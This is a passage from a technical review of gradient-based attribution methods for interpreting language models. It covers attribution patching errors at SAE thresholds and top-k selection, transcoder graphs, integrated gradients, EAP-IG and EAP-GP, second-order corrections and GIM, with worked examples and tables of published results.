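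The test covers one small model and one task, and it leaves out the early layers where Marks and colleagues found the largest errors. The sample may also contain fewer than 2,500 distinct features, since that total is exactly 50 per prompt and the same feature could be counted once for each prompt.

Accurate feature scores also don't guarantee that the features explain the behaviour. Marks and colleagues include each reconstruction error in their circuits as a separate component. With these errors included, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

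### Gradients that pass through an encoder

An edge between two features needs a different gradient. Let u be the activation of an earlier feature and d the activation of a later one. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect of the edge as

∂M/∂d × ∂d/∂u × (u′ − u).

The middle factor describes how the later feature responds to the earlier one, so it depends on the later SAE's encoder and activation rule. If the later feature is off on the clean prompt, this factor is zero.

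The table shows the resulting error for a later feature with a threshold of 1. The last column is for a ReLU with the same threshold, max(0, z − 1). Both rules have a slope of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the gradient makes the same prediction for both.

| Pre-activation | Gradient's prediction | True change, JumpReLU | True change, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 → 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
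| 1.2 → 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 → 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.01 → 0.99 | −0.02 | −1.01 | −0.01 |

The gradient is exact as long as the feature stays on. If a patch lowers the pre-activation below the threshold to z′, the error is |z′ − 1| for ReLU and |z′| for JumpReLU. A small patch that ends just below the threshold therefore causes a small error with ReLU but an error of about 1 with JumpReLU. In the last row, the JumpReLU prediction is about 50 times too small even though the patch is tiny and linear scores are usually more accurate for smaller patches.

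Integrating the ordinary gradient misses JumpReLU's jump of 1 at the threshold. Between 1.2 and 0.8, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.2, which is exactly right only for a ReLU shifted to the same threshold. Adding more points doesn't help, because the slope is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist.

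### Competition in top-k

In a top-k autoencoder, a feature can switch on even if its own pre-activation doesn't change. Suppose k = 2 and features A, B and C have pre-activations of 3.00, 1.05 and 1.00, so A and B are on. A patch lowers B's pre-activation to 0.95 and leaves the others unchanged. C replaces B in the top two, so B's activation falls by 1.05 and C's rises by 1.00. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.10 for B and no change for C.

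Such swaps are common because many features have pre-activations just below the cutoff. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, scaled one feature at a time and recorded how the features of an SAE one layer later changed. In five public pairs of top-k SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed the later SAE's set of selected features in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the set accounted on average for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the change in the later SAE's features.

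Li compared the gradient's prediction, which keeps the original top-k selection, with a corrected version. The correction uses the gradient to predict every later pre-activation, including those of inactive features, and then applies the top-k rule again. In the example with A, B and C, the corrected version predicts pre-activations of 3.00, 0.95 and 1.00, selects A and C, and gets both changes right. Kramár and colleagues use the same idea in the QK fix for saturated attention.

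The table gives median relative errors. The relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change in the later features, so a method that always predicted no change would score 1.

| SAE pair | Gradient, feature zeroed | Gradient, feature halved | Gradient, feature cut by 10% | Reselected, feature zeroed | Reselected, feature halved | Reselected, feature cut by 10% |
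|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3–4, top-k | 0.739 | 0.702 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6–7, top-k | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, top-k | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.018 | 0.128 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3–4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

When a feature in a top-k SAE is removed or halved, the gradient predicts the effect only a little better than assuming no change. The last two rows are for the same model and layers, and the error is about ten times smaller with ReLU than with top-k. The activation rule probably explains most of this gap, but it may not explain all of it because the two releases also differ in their training. With ReLU, setting a feature to zero still switched some later feature on or off in 69% of cases, but those features accounted for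 only 5% of the change.

The low errors for a 10% cut are medians, so they do not reflect the minority of cases with larger errors. A 10% cut still changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases, causing jumps that the gradient does not capture.

More accurate derivatives for the active features can't solve the problem. If features that enter account for 36% of the squared change, a prediction that omits them has a relative error of at least √0.36 = 0.6. Across the public pairs, 80% to 90% of the features that reselection predicted would enter did enter, and it correctly predicted 82% to 92% of all the features that entered.

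Li proves that reselection is exact if the layers between the two SAEs respond linearly to the patch. It is less accurate for large changes. On the Pythia-70M pair in the first row of the table, setting all 16 active features to zero together gave an error of 0.670 with reselection and 0.631 without it. Rerunning the layer was faster than reselection in most of Li's timings. On an Nvidia A100, 48 exact interventions at one position took 2.93 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for reselection. The SAEs in these pairs are one layer apart, so an exact run has little to recompute. Li didn't measure the error for a JumpReLU pair.

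### The features jump, but the model doesn't

Features can swap suddenly without a sudden change in the model's own activation. In the top-k example, suppose the directions of B and C have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Replacing B with C then moves the reconstruction by 1.03. If the model's activation moved by only 0.2, the reconstruction error e must have changed by at least 0.83 to make up the difference.

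This happened in the real SAEs. In the public top-k pairs, the features that entered or left the top k typically moved the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the model's activation moved, and the change in the error term e cancelled the excess.

As a result, better predictions of the features can give worse predictions of the output. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement by inserting each method's predicted features into the model while keeping e at its original value. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error in the logit difference was 0.146 for the ordinary gradient, 0.285 for reselection, and 0.237 for predicting no change.

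Errors of this kind also affect paths through more than one SAE. When Li decoded the predicted features at a middle layer and used the result to predict features at the next layer, the relative error was 0.884 without reselection and 0.999 with it. Taking the derivative through both layers of the model and skipping the middle SAE reduced the error to 0.053. This supports Marks and colleagues' decision to copy gradients past the SAE when they score components. Edge scores have to include the encoder, so a researcher has to decide whether e should stay fixed or change with the activation.

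### Surrogate gradients

The standard way to train a JumpReLU SAE uses an artificial gradient at the threshold. This gradient is meant to train the threshold and doesn't predict the effect of a patch.

A tiny change in θ usually leaves every feature in a batch on or off as before, so the training loss doesn't change and the ordinary gradient for θ is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace the derivative of a feature's activation with respect to θ by

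−(θ/w) K((z − θ)/w),

where K is 1 if its argument is between −½ and ½ and 0 otherwise. Only inputs in a window of width w around the threshold contribute. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes this as smearing the jump over a small interval and averaging over the batch.

The average is meaningful because the loss averaged over all inputs changes smoothly with the threshold θ. Raising θ slightly switches the feature off on inputs whose pre-activations are just above it, so the effect depends on how densely pre-activations cluster there. Dividing the fraction of inputs whose pre-activations fall in the window by the window's width gives an estimate of that density. If 4 of the 4,096 inputs in a batch fall in a window of width 0.001, the estimate is (4/4,096)/0.001, or about 0.98.

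The effect of a patch instead depends on whether one particular pre-activation crosses the threshold. In the earlier example, 1.2 and 0.9 are both far outside a window of width 0.001 around 1, so this kind of surrogate would contribute nothing at either value. Inside the window, it would contribute a slope of magnitude 1,000, which has no useful relation to how far the patch moves the pre-activation.

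The pseudocode from Rajamanoharan and colleagues applies the surrogate derivative only to the threshold. The derivative with respect to the input is still 0 for an inactive feature and 1 for an active one, so a researcher who backpropagates through this code gets the ordinary gradient, with all of its errors at the jump.

### Attribution with transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) make the effects between features linear by changing the model they differentiate. They use transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

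For a given prompt, they build a replacement model in three steps:

1. Replace every MLP layer with transcoder features.
2. Add the remaining reconstruction errors as constants, so that every layer's output matches the original.
3. Fix the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their values on this prompt.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own JumpReLU thresholds. The pre-activation of a feature t is therefore a weighted sum,

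hₜ = Σₛ wₛₜaₛ + constant,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and the constant collects the contributions of the token embeddings and the reconstruction errors. The weight wₛₜ is an ordinary derivative, but here it is exact for a change of any size in aₛ, if the other features stay fixed.

Suppose a feature has pre-activation h = 0.5a₁ + 0.3a₂ + 0.2, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, so h is 1.5. Setting a₁ to zero lowers h by 1.0, to 0.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, this switches it off, and its activation falls by 1.5. The weights give the exact change in the pre-activation, but effects along longer paths through the network can still push a feature across its threshold, where its activation jumps.

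Errors that would otherwise appear in the gradient now appear as differences between the replacement model and the real one. The two agree exactly on the original prompt, but after a patch, the real model's attention and normalization can change, and its MLP layers may respond differently from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation.

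One test compared the approximation with real ablations in an 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, every feature in the graph was ablated and the effect on later features was measured. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72, which suggests that the graph is a fairly good guide to which effects are large.

A second test compared the predicted and real values of the full change in activations after a perturbation. One layer later, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The lowest possible error at that cosine similarity is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, when the prediction has the ideal length, so most of the error at this layer seems to be in the direction. The errors grew over later layers, especially in the predicted size of the change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are the cause.

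They also froze the attention weights in the real model for this second test, so its figures leave out any error from attention. That error can be total, because these graphs give queries and keys no credit, however large their true effects are. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before "Sally" matches the current word. The graph traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but gives no credit to the match that directed the attention there.

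The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they can't show that one feature matters because it keeps another switched off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. This suppression appeared in a comparison of prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, which included features active in only one of the two.

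## Do interpolated gradients and second-order terms correct the score?

Averaging the gradient along a component's own patch recovers its true effect, and adding a second-order term often removes much of the error. But doing either separately for every component can take more compute than running the exact ablations. The versions that use less compute change all the components together, so they estimate each component's share of a joint effect instead of the effect of patching it alone.

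### Integrating the gradient for one component

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, replace the slope at the clean activation with the average slope along the patch. If the activation moves in a straight line from a to a + δ, and t is the fraction of the way it has gone, the metric changes at the rate ∇M(a + tδ)·δ. Adding up these changes gives

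M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of the gradient equals the true effect however much the metric curves, as long as the metric doesn't jump. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points, S, and the only remaining error comes from estimating the average gradient from those points.

The midpoint rule divides the patch into S equal steps and takes the gradient at the middle of each. For the saturated attention head whose score margin falls from 6 to −2, four steps have midpoints at margins of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The slopes there are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197, which average 0.111. Multiplying the average by the margin's change of −8 gives an estimate of −0.890. The true change is −0.878, and the linear estimate was −0.020.

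Placement matters when there are only a few points. Five evenly spaced points that include the clean end but not the corrupted end give −0.779, which is 11% too small, because one of the five falls in the flat region where the patch starts.

### Why separate integrals don't save compute

Each point on the path needs a forward pass, with one component set partway between its two values, and then a backward pass. Exact patching needs only one forward pass for the same component. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, as Nanda assumes, a four-point integral uses as much compute as 12 exact patches and is less accurate.

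Zhang and Wang estimate that computing ten-point integrals for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Computing the exact effects, which they used as a reference, takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

Measured times show the same problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compared several methods on the 14,336 neurons of one MLP layer in Gemma-2-9B. The corrections covered only the 256 neurons with the largest linear scores and left the other scores unchanged. The table gives the results for IOI.

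| Method | Neurons corrected or patched | Seconds per layer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0.3 | 1.47% |
| One second-order step | 256 | 18.7 | 1.32% |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 256 | 73.8 | 1.31% |
| Five second-order steps | 256 | 169.2 | 1.31% |
| Exact patching | 14,336 | 125.2 | 0% |

Implementation probably explains part of the gap. On factual completion, patching the whole layer took 53.4 seconds, while the four-point integrals took 73.3. Four points for 256 neurons should require 1,024 forward and backward passes, which is less work than the 14,336 forward passes needed to patch the layer, so the patching runs must have used the hardware more efficiently.

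### Moving everything together

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid separate paths by moving the model's input instead. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. If z and z′ are the two sets of embeddings, it runs the model on

z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, 2, …, m.

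A backward pass on each blend gives the gradient at every component's input. The method averages these gradients over the m blends and multiplies the average by the change in the earlier component's output. Ordinary edge attribution patching uses a single gradient in place of the average. With m = 5, scoring the whole model takes five forward and five backward passes, plus the usual runs to collect the activations.

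Every activation in the network now moves at once, so the result is no longer the integral for a single patch. Suppose the activations x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table compares the scores for x under two of the earlier rules. The last column shows the gradient averaged as x and y fall together.

| Metric | True effect of patching x alone | Linear score | Score when x and y move together |
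|---|---|---|---|
| xy | −1 | −1 | −½ |
| x + y − xy | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The linear score is exact in both rows, and moving x and y together makes it wrong. But the two scores of −½ add up to −1, the exact effect of patching x and y together. The joint path divides the cross term equally between the two components. In the second row, this gives nonzero scores to two redundant components that single patches can't detect, so a researcher choosing a circuit would keep them.

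Blending the embeddings introduces another error, because later activations don't usually move in a straight line when the input does. Suppose an input x rises from 0 to 1, a component computes u = x², and the metric is u². The gradient with respect to u is 2u = 2x², which averages ⅔ over the path. Multiplying that average by the activation's change of 1 gives a score of ⅔, but the metric rises by 1. Moving u itself in a straight line from 0 to 1 would give the correct score of 1.

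Marks and colleagues' version, which they use for sparse features, interpolates the activations themselves. It processes the components in one attention or MLP layer together but needs a separate set of passes for each layer, so deeper models need more passes. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as EAP-IG on their tasks.

### Better circuits without smaller errors

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG and ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) with exact patching of every edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's errors were smaller than EAP's on most tasks, but only by a tiny fraction of their size. Its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but had a lower Kendall rank correlation. The highest-ranked edges matter more for a circuit, and there EAP-IG agreed better with exact patching than EAP did, though only for about the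 first 50 edges.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the ordinary scores. On subject-verb agreement, circuits from the ordinary scores were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked a crucial edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On IOI, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

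The number of steps made little difference once there were three or more. This is surprising, since Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral within 5%. Hanna and colleagues suggest that either matched prompts have similar activations, so a few points are enough, or finding a good circuit doesn't require an accurate integral. Their other results support the second explanation. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, with no intermediate points, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement.

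### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object that a straight path can spend much of its length in saturated regions. For one IOI edge in GPT-2 small, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method lets the model's output determine the path. From the current activation γ, it computes the gradient q of the squared distance between the current output and the output with the corrupted activation, then moves to

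γ − q/‖q‖.

After k such steps, it averages the gradients of the loss along the path and multiplies the average by the original activation gap.

The table shows the faithfulness of circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, about 800 of 32,491.

| Method | IOI | Time | Greater-Than | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
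| EAP-GP, five steps | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on IOI is large, but EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG. On a task about gender stereotypes, EAP-GP scored 92.7%, compared with 90.8% for EAP-IG. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient used to choose the path becomes small and unstable near the corrupted input, so later steps mostly add noise.

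EAP-GP's score doesn't estimate an integral, so more steps won't necessarily improve it. On a curved path, the gradient theorem requires multiplying each gradient by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP multiplies them all by the straight-line difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Its update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation.

Flat regions don't cause error in the exact integral either. The gradient is close to zero there because the metric is hardly changing, and leaving them out exaggerates the effect. In the attention example, averaging the slope only between margins of 2 and −2 would give a change of −1.52, which is impossible for a weight that starts at 0.9975. EAP-GP may find better circuits for other reasons, but its faithfulness results don't show that its scores are closer to real ablations.

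### Variation between prompts

Scores from an accurate integral would still differ between prompts, because the true effects vary too. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured this variation in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For edge attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

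They attribute the increase to noise from the gradient estimate. A mean that is too small could also cause it, because the estimates generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. Averaging reduces this kind of variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is small for a strong edge but can easily reorder edges near the cutoff.

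Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of each dataset to measure how much the circuits varied, using GPT-2 small and two Llama models on three tasks. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index was 0.561. For two circuits of equal size, about 72% of the edges in each would also appear in the other. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs.

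Different versions of the method also produced different circuits. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuit from averaged clean and corrupted gradients had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But the two had only nine and six edges, so they shared just one. The circuits from all seven versions also failed to match the model's answer on at least 69% of inputs, so this compares circuits that don't work. The results for Greater-Than are more informative. Interpolating activations instead of inputs gave a circuit with an index of 0.098 with the most typical one, although six of the seven circuits had almost the same error, 19% or 20%.

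### Adding the quadratic term

Zhang and Wang propose staying at the clean activation and adding the quadratic part of the error:

corrected score = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

The formula doesn't require the whole Hessian H. It needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which a computer can get by differentiating twice:

1. Compute the gradient ∇M and keep a record of the calculation.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result is Hδ.
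3. Take the dot product with δ, halve it and add it to the linear score.

This takes one forward and two backward passes. Zhang and Wang measured 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

The second-order correction uses only the curvature at the starting point, so it removes little of the error when a patch starts deep in a flat region. For the saturated head, the second derivative at a margin of 6 is −0.00245. Multiplying half of this by 8² adds −0.079 to the linear estimate, for a total of −0.098, which is still about nine times too small.

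The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and applies the correction at the start of each one. If aₖ = a + (k/K)δ, the score is

Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with k running from 0 to K − 1.

Using K steps reduces the bound on the remaining error from L₃‖δ‖³/6 to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²), if L₃ limits how fast the curvature changes between any two points on the path. Doubling K therefore cuts the bound to a quarter.

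Within each step, the quadratic term estimates the slope at the middle of the step from the curvature. Taking the gradient at that midpoint gives the slope directly, without the extra derivative. Under the same condition, the error bound for K midpoint gradients is L₃‖δ‖³/(24K²), which is a quarter of the bound for K second-order steps and takes half as many backward passes. The table compares the two methods on the saturated head, where the true change is −0.878.

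| Method | Backward passes | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 1 | −0.020 |
| One second-order step | 2 | −0.098 |
| Five second-order steps | 10 | −0.920 |
| One midpoint gradient | 1 | −0.840 |
| Two midpoint gradients | 2 | −1.071 |
| Four midpoint gradients | 4 | −0.890 |
| Eight midpoint gradients | 8 | −0.882 |

The single midpoint does well partly by luck, since using two points gives a worse result. A single second-order step does have the practical advantage of reusing the clean forward pass. All the other corrections in the table need new forward passes.

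### How much the corrections helped

For most heads, one second-order step removes most of the error. Zhang and Wang report that the median error for attention heads fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 small and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. For the residual stream in Pythia-410M, it fell from 45.4% to 13.6%.

The correction lowered the median error in Pythia-410M from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons measured before the activation function. Scoring them after the activation function still works better, with an error of 4.3% without the correction and 4.0% with it.

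The results for the five most important heads are much less consistent. The table gives top-5 relative errors. A dash means that Zhang and Wang considered integrated gradients to require too much compute.

| Model and task | Linear score | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
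| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, five interpolation steps removed more than 80% of the error. In GPT-2 small, even a single step moved head 11 in layer 4 from 27th to 12th place, so all 20 of the most important heads appeared in the estimated top 20.

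In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on the same task. The patches there are long enough that the curvature changes substantially along them, so extending the initial curvature over the whole patch overshoots. The overshoot didn't affect every head and seems to be concentrated in the most important ones. In a separate test in the same model, with replacement activations from other IOI prompts, one step lowered the median error from 13.3% to 8.5%.

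Factual completion improved least. After five steps, the errors still ranged from 32% to 64%.

### Errors that integration should have removed

Curvature alone can't easily explain these large remaining errors. Zhang and Wang integrated the gradient separately for each head, so their estimates should approach the exact effects as the number of points grows. Yet on three factual tasks, ten-point integration and five second-order steps left almost the same error, between 32% and 64%. Two different approximations of the same integral probably wouldn't agree so closely if both were still far from its value.

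Pythia-410M on IOI is even harder to explain. The error of integrated gradients rose from 17.3% with ten points to 18.5% with 35, though it should approach zero as points are added. Zhang and Wang cite the 18.5% as evidence that five second-order steps, with an error of 18.0%, can be more accurate than an integral that needs much more computation. They also say that extra second-order steps reduced the error at the predicted rate of 1/K². At that rate, five steps would have cut the one-step error of 47.5% to about 2%.

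Most likely, the integral and the reference measured slightly different quantities for some of the top heads, or the top-5 error includes something other than approximation error. The mismatch can't affect every head, because the median errors fell to about 1%. If this is right, much of the top-5 error reported for attribution patching on factual completion isn't due to the linear approximation either. In Pythia-410M, the corrections removed less than five percentage points of the 68.7% top-5 error.

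### Can one product correct every component?

Zhang and Wang argue that the second-order correction scales to large models because one Hessian-vector product serves every component. The idea is to put all the activation gaps into one long vector δ, compute Hδ once, and read off the part that belongs to each component. But the part for component i gives

½δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first term is the component's own curvature, which the correction should include. The rest is half of each cross term between this component and the others, and these cross terms do not contribute to the effect of patching this component alone.

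In the earlier example M = (x + y)², the true effect of patching either x or y is 3, and the linear score is 2. A separate product for x adds a correction of 1, which gives the exact effect, 3. The shared product adds a correction of 2 for each component, so both scores become 4. The error is still 1, but it is now an overestimate. The two scores add up to 8, the joint effect of both patches.

To second order, the shared product gives the same scores as integrated gradients when all activations move together in straight lines. Zhang and Wang criticize EAP-IG for mixing interactions into its scores, but the shared product also mixes them in.

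The cross terms are also large in practice. For each head, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* divided the square root of the sum of the squared cross terms by the head's own curvature, using IOI in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 with 32 heads and 77.2 with all 1,152. Cross terms with opposite signs can partly cancel, but with a ratio of 77, even a small remainder could exceed the head's own curvature.

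Multiplying each component's gap by +1 or −1 at random separates the component's own curvature from the cross terms, which average out over many products. But the noise falls only with the square root of the number of products, so at a ratio of 77.2 it would take about 6,000 products to make the noise as small as the curvature. Computing one product for each of the 1,152 heads takes fewer products and gives the exact curvature. It also gives every cross term between pairs of heads, so the much larger number that Zhang and Wang quote for this, proportional to the square of the number of components, isn't necessary.

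Separate products are slow to compute, however. On factual completion in Qwen3-8B, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measured 0.13 seconds for one product and 0.009 seconds for one exact patch, so a product took about as long as 15 patches. The patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time, which favoured the patches. Even so, a separate product is worth computing only if it is at least as fast as a forward pass.

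It isn't clear which calculation the reported running times refer to. Zhang and Wang's algorithm corrects one component at a time, and their large improvements on IOI suggest that they used separate products, since cross terms of this size would probably have made the scores worse. If so, five second-order steps on Llama-3.1-8B need as many backward passes per head as the ten-point integrals that they considered too computationally demanding. For edges, they report 5.8 seconds for one-step corrections to 32,491 edges on 100 examples in GPT-2 small, which is far too fast for more than three million separate products. They report a shorter time, 4.5 seconds, for five steps.

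Sharing runs between components is even harder with the multi-step version. Its later steps need a run in which only one component has moved partway to its ablated value, but a shared run would have to move all of them together.

### Results on circuit benchmarks

Zhang and Wang also tested the corrected scores on the MIB benchmark, where they say they scored each edge in isolation. The table gives CPR, which is higher for circuits that help the model perform the task, followed by CMD, which measures distance from the full model's behaviour and should be low. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out edges that count against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does.

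| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | One second-order step | Five second-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.11 / 0.025 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.57 / 0.018 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 0.95 / 0.060 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 1.35 / 0.051 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
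| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.80 / 0.092 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.76 / 0.024 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Five second-order steps beat both gradient methods on both measures in five of the six settings. The exception is IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG has the highest CPR, 3.29 compared with 2.15. The uncorrected scores have the lowest CMD there, so no method is best on both measures.

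EAP-IG's advantage in that case could come from moving all the activations together, since the benchmark also removes many edges at once. But by that reasoning, EAP-IG should also have beaten the isolated scores in the other five settings, where it did worse.

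## Do altered backward passes give better scores?

Some methods keep attribution patching's single backward pass but change how the gradient passes through certain operations. For whole layers on IOI, one such method, RelP, agrees much better with exact patching than the linear score does. Another, GIM, finds circuits that perform better on a benchmark, but its scores for the most important heads are usually further from the true effects. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so its scores should differ from the effects of single ablations when components are redundant.

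### When two keys carry the same information

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), mainly to handle redundancy inside attention. If a head attends to two positions that hold the same information, lowering one position's score shifts attention to the other, and the head's output barely changes. The paper calls this attention self-repair.

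The derivative of the softmax shows why the gradient is small in this case. Let pₖ be the attention weight on position k, and let gₖ be the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient on the score sⱼ is

∂M/∂sⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

If all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, the differences between them are zero. Only positions with tiny weights still contribute.

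Suppose a query's scores for three positions are 4, 4 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. The metric rises by 1 for each unit of attention on either of the first two positions and doesn't depend on attention on the third. A patch to one of the first two keys lowers its score from 4 to −4.

| Keys patched | True effect | Linear score, or sum of scores | With GIM's softmax rule |
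|---|---|---|---|
| First only | −0.009 | −0.036 | −0.237 |
| Second only | −0.009 | −0.036 | −0.237 |
| Both | −0.956 | −0.072 | −0.475 |

The linear score for each key is small because the key's true effect is small, and here the score is four times that effect. But the two scores add up to only a thirteenth of the joint effect. With GIM's rule, the sum is much closer to the joint effect, but each key's score is about 27 times its true effect.

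To look for such cases in real models, the researchers kept lists of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1%. They counted a list as a case of self-repair if at least two of its weights exceeded 0.01 and the gradients on those weights were nearly equal. Every input had such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

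### What GIM changes

The forward pass stays the same, and GIM changes three rules in the backward pass:

- **Softmax:** It divides the attention scores by 2 and recomputes the weights before taking the derivative. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. With these weights in the formula, the gradient on each of the first two scores rises from 0.0045 to 0.030.
- **Normalization:** It holds the scale fixed, as Nanda proposed.
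- **Products:** It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities. These products are queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches of a gated MLP layer, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input.

The halving is meant to prevent double counting. Suppose an activation X = 3 feeds both a query, Q = 4X, and a key, K = 5X, so their product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it counts X once through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient gives the correct drop of 180.

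Halving doesn't work as well for smaller changes. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. In this example, halving reduces the error only if the patch removes more than half of X. Halving also makes the estimate worse for a component that affects only the query, because the product is linear in that component. The ordinary score is therefore exact, and the halved score is half the true effect. The paper acknowledges this second problem and calls the rule an oversimplification.

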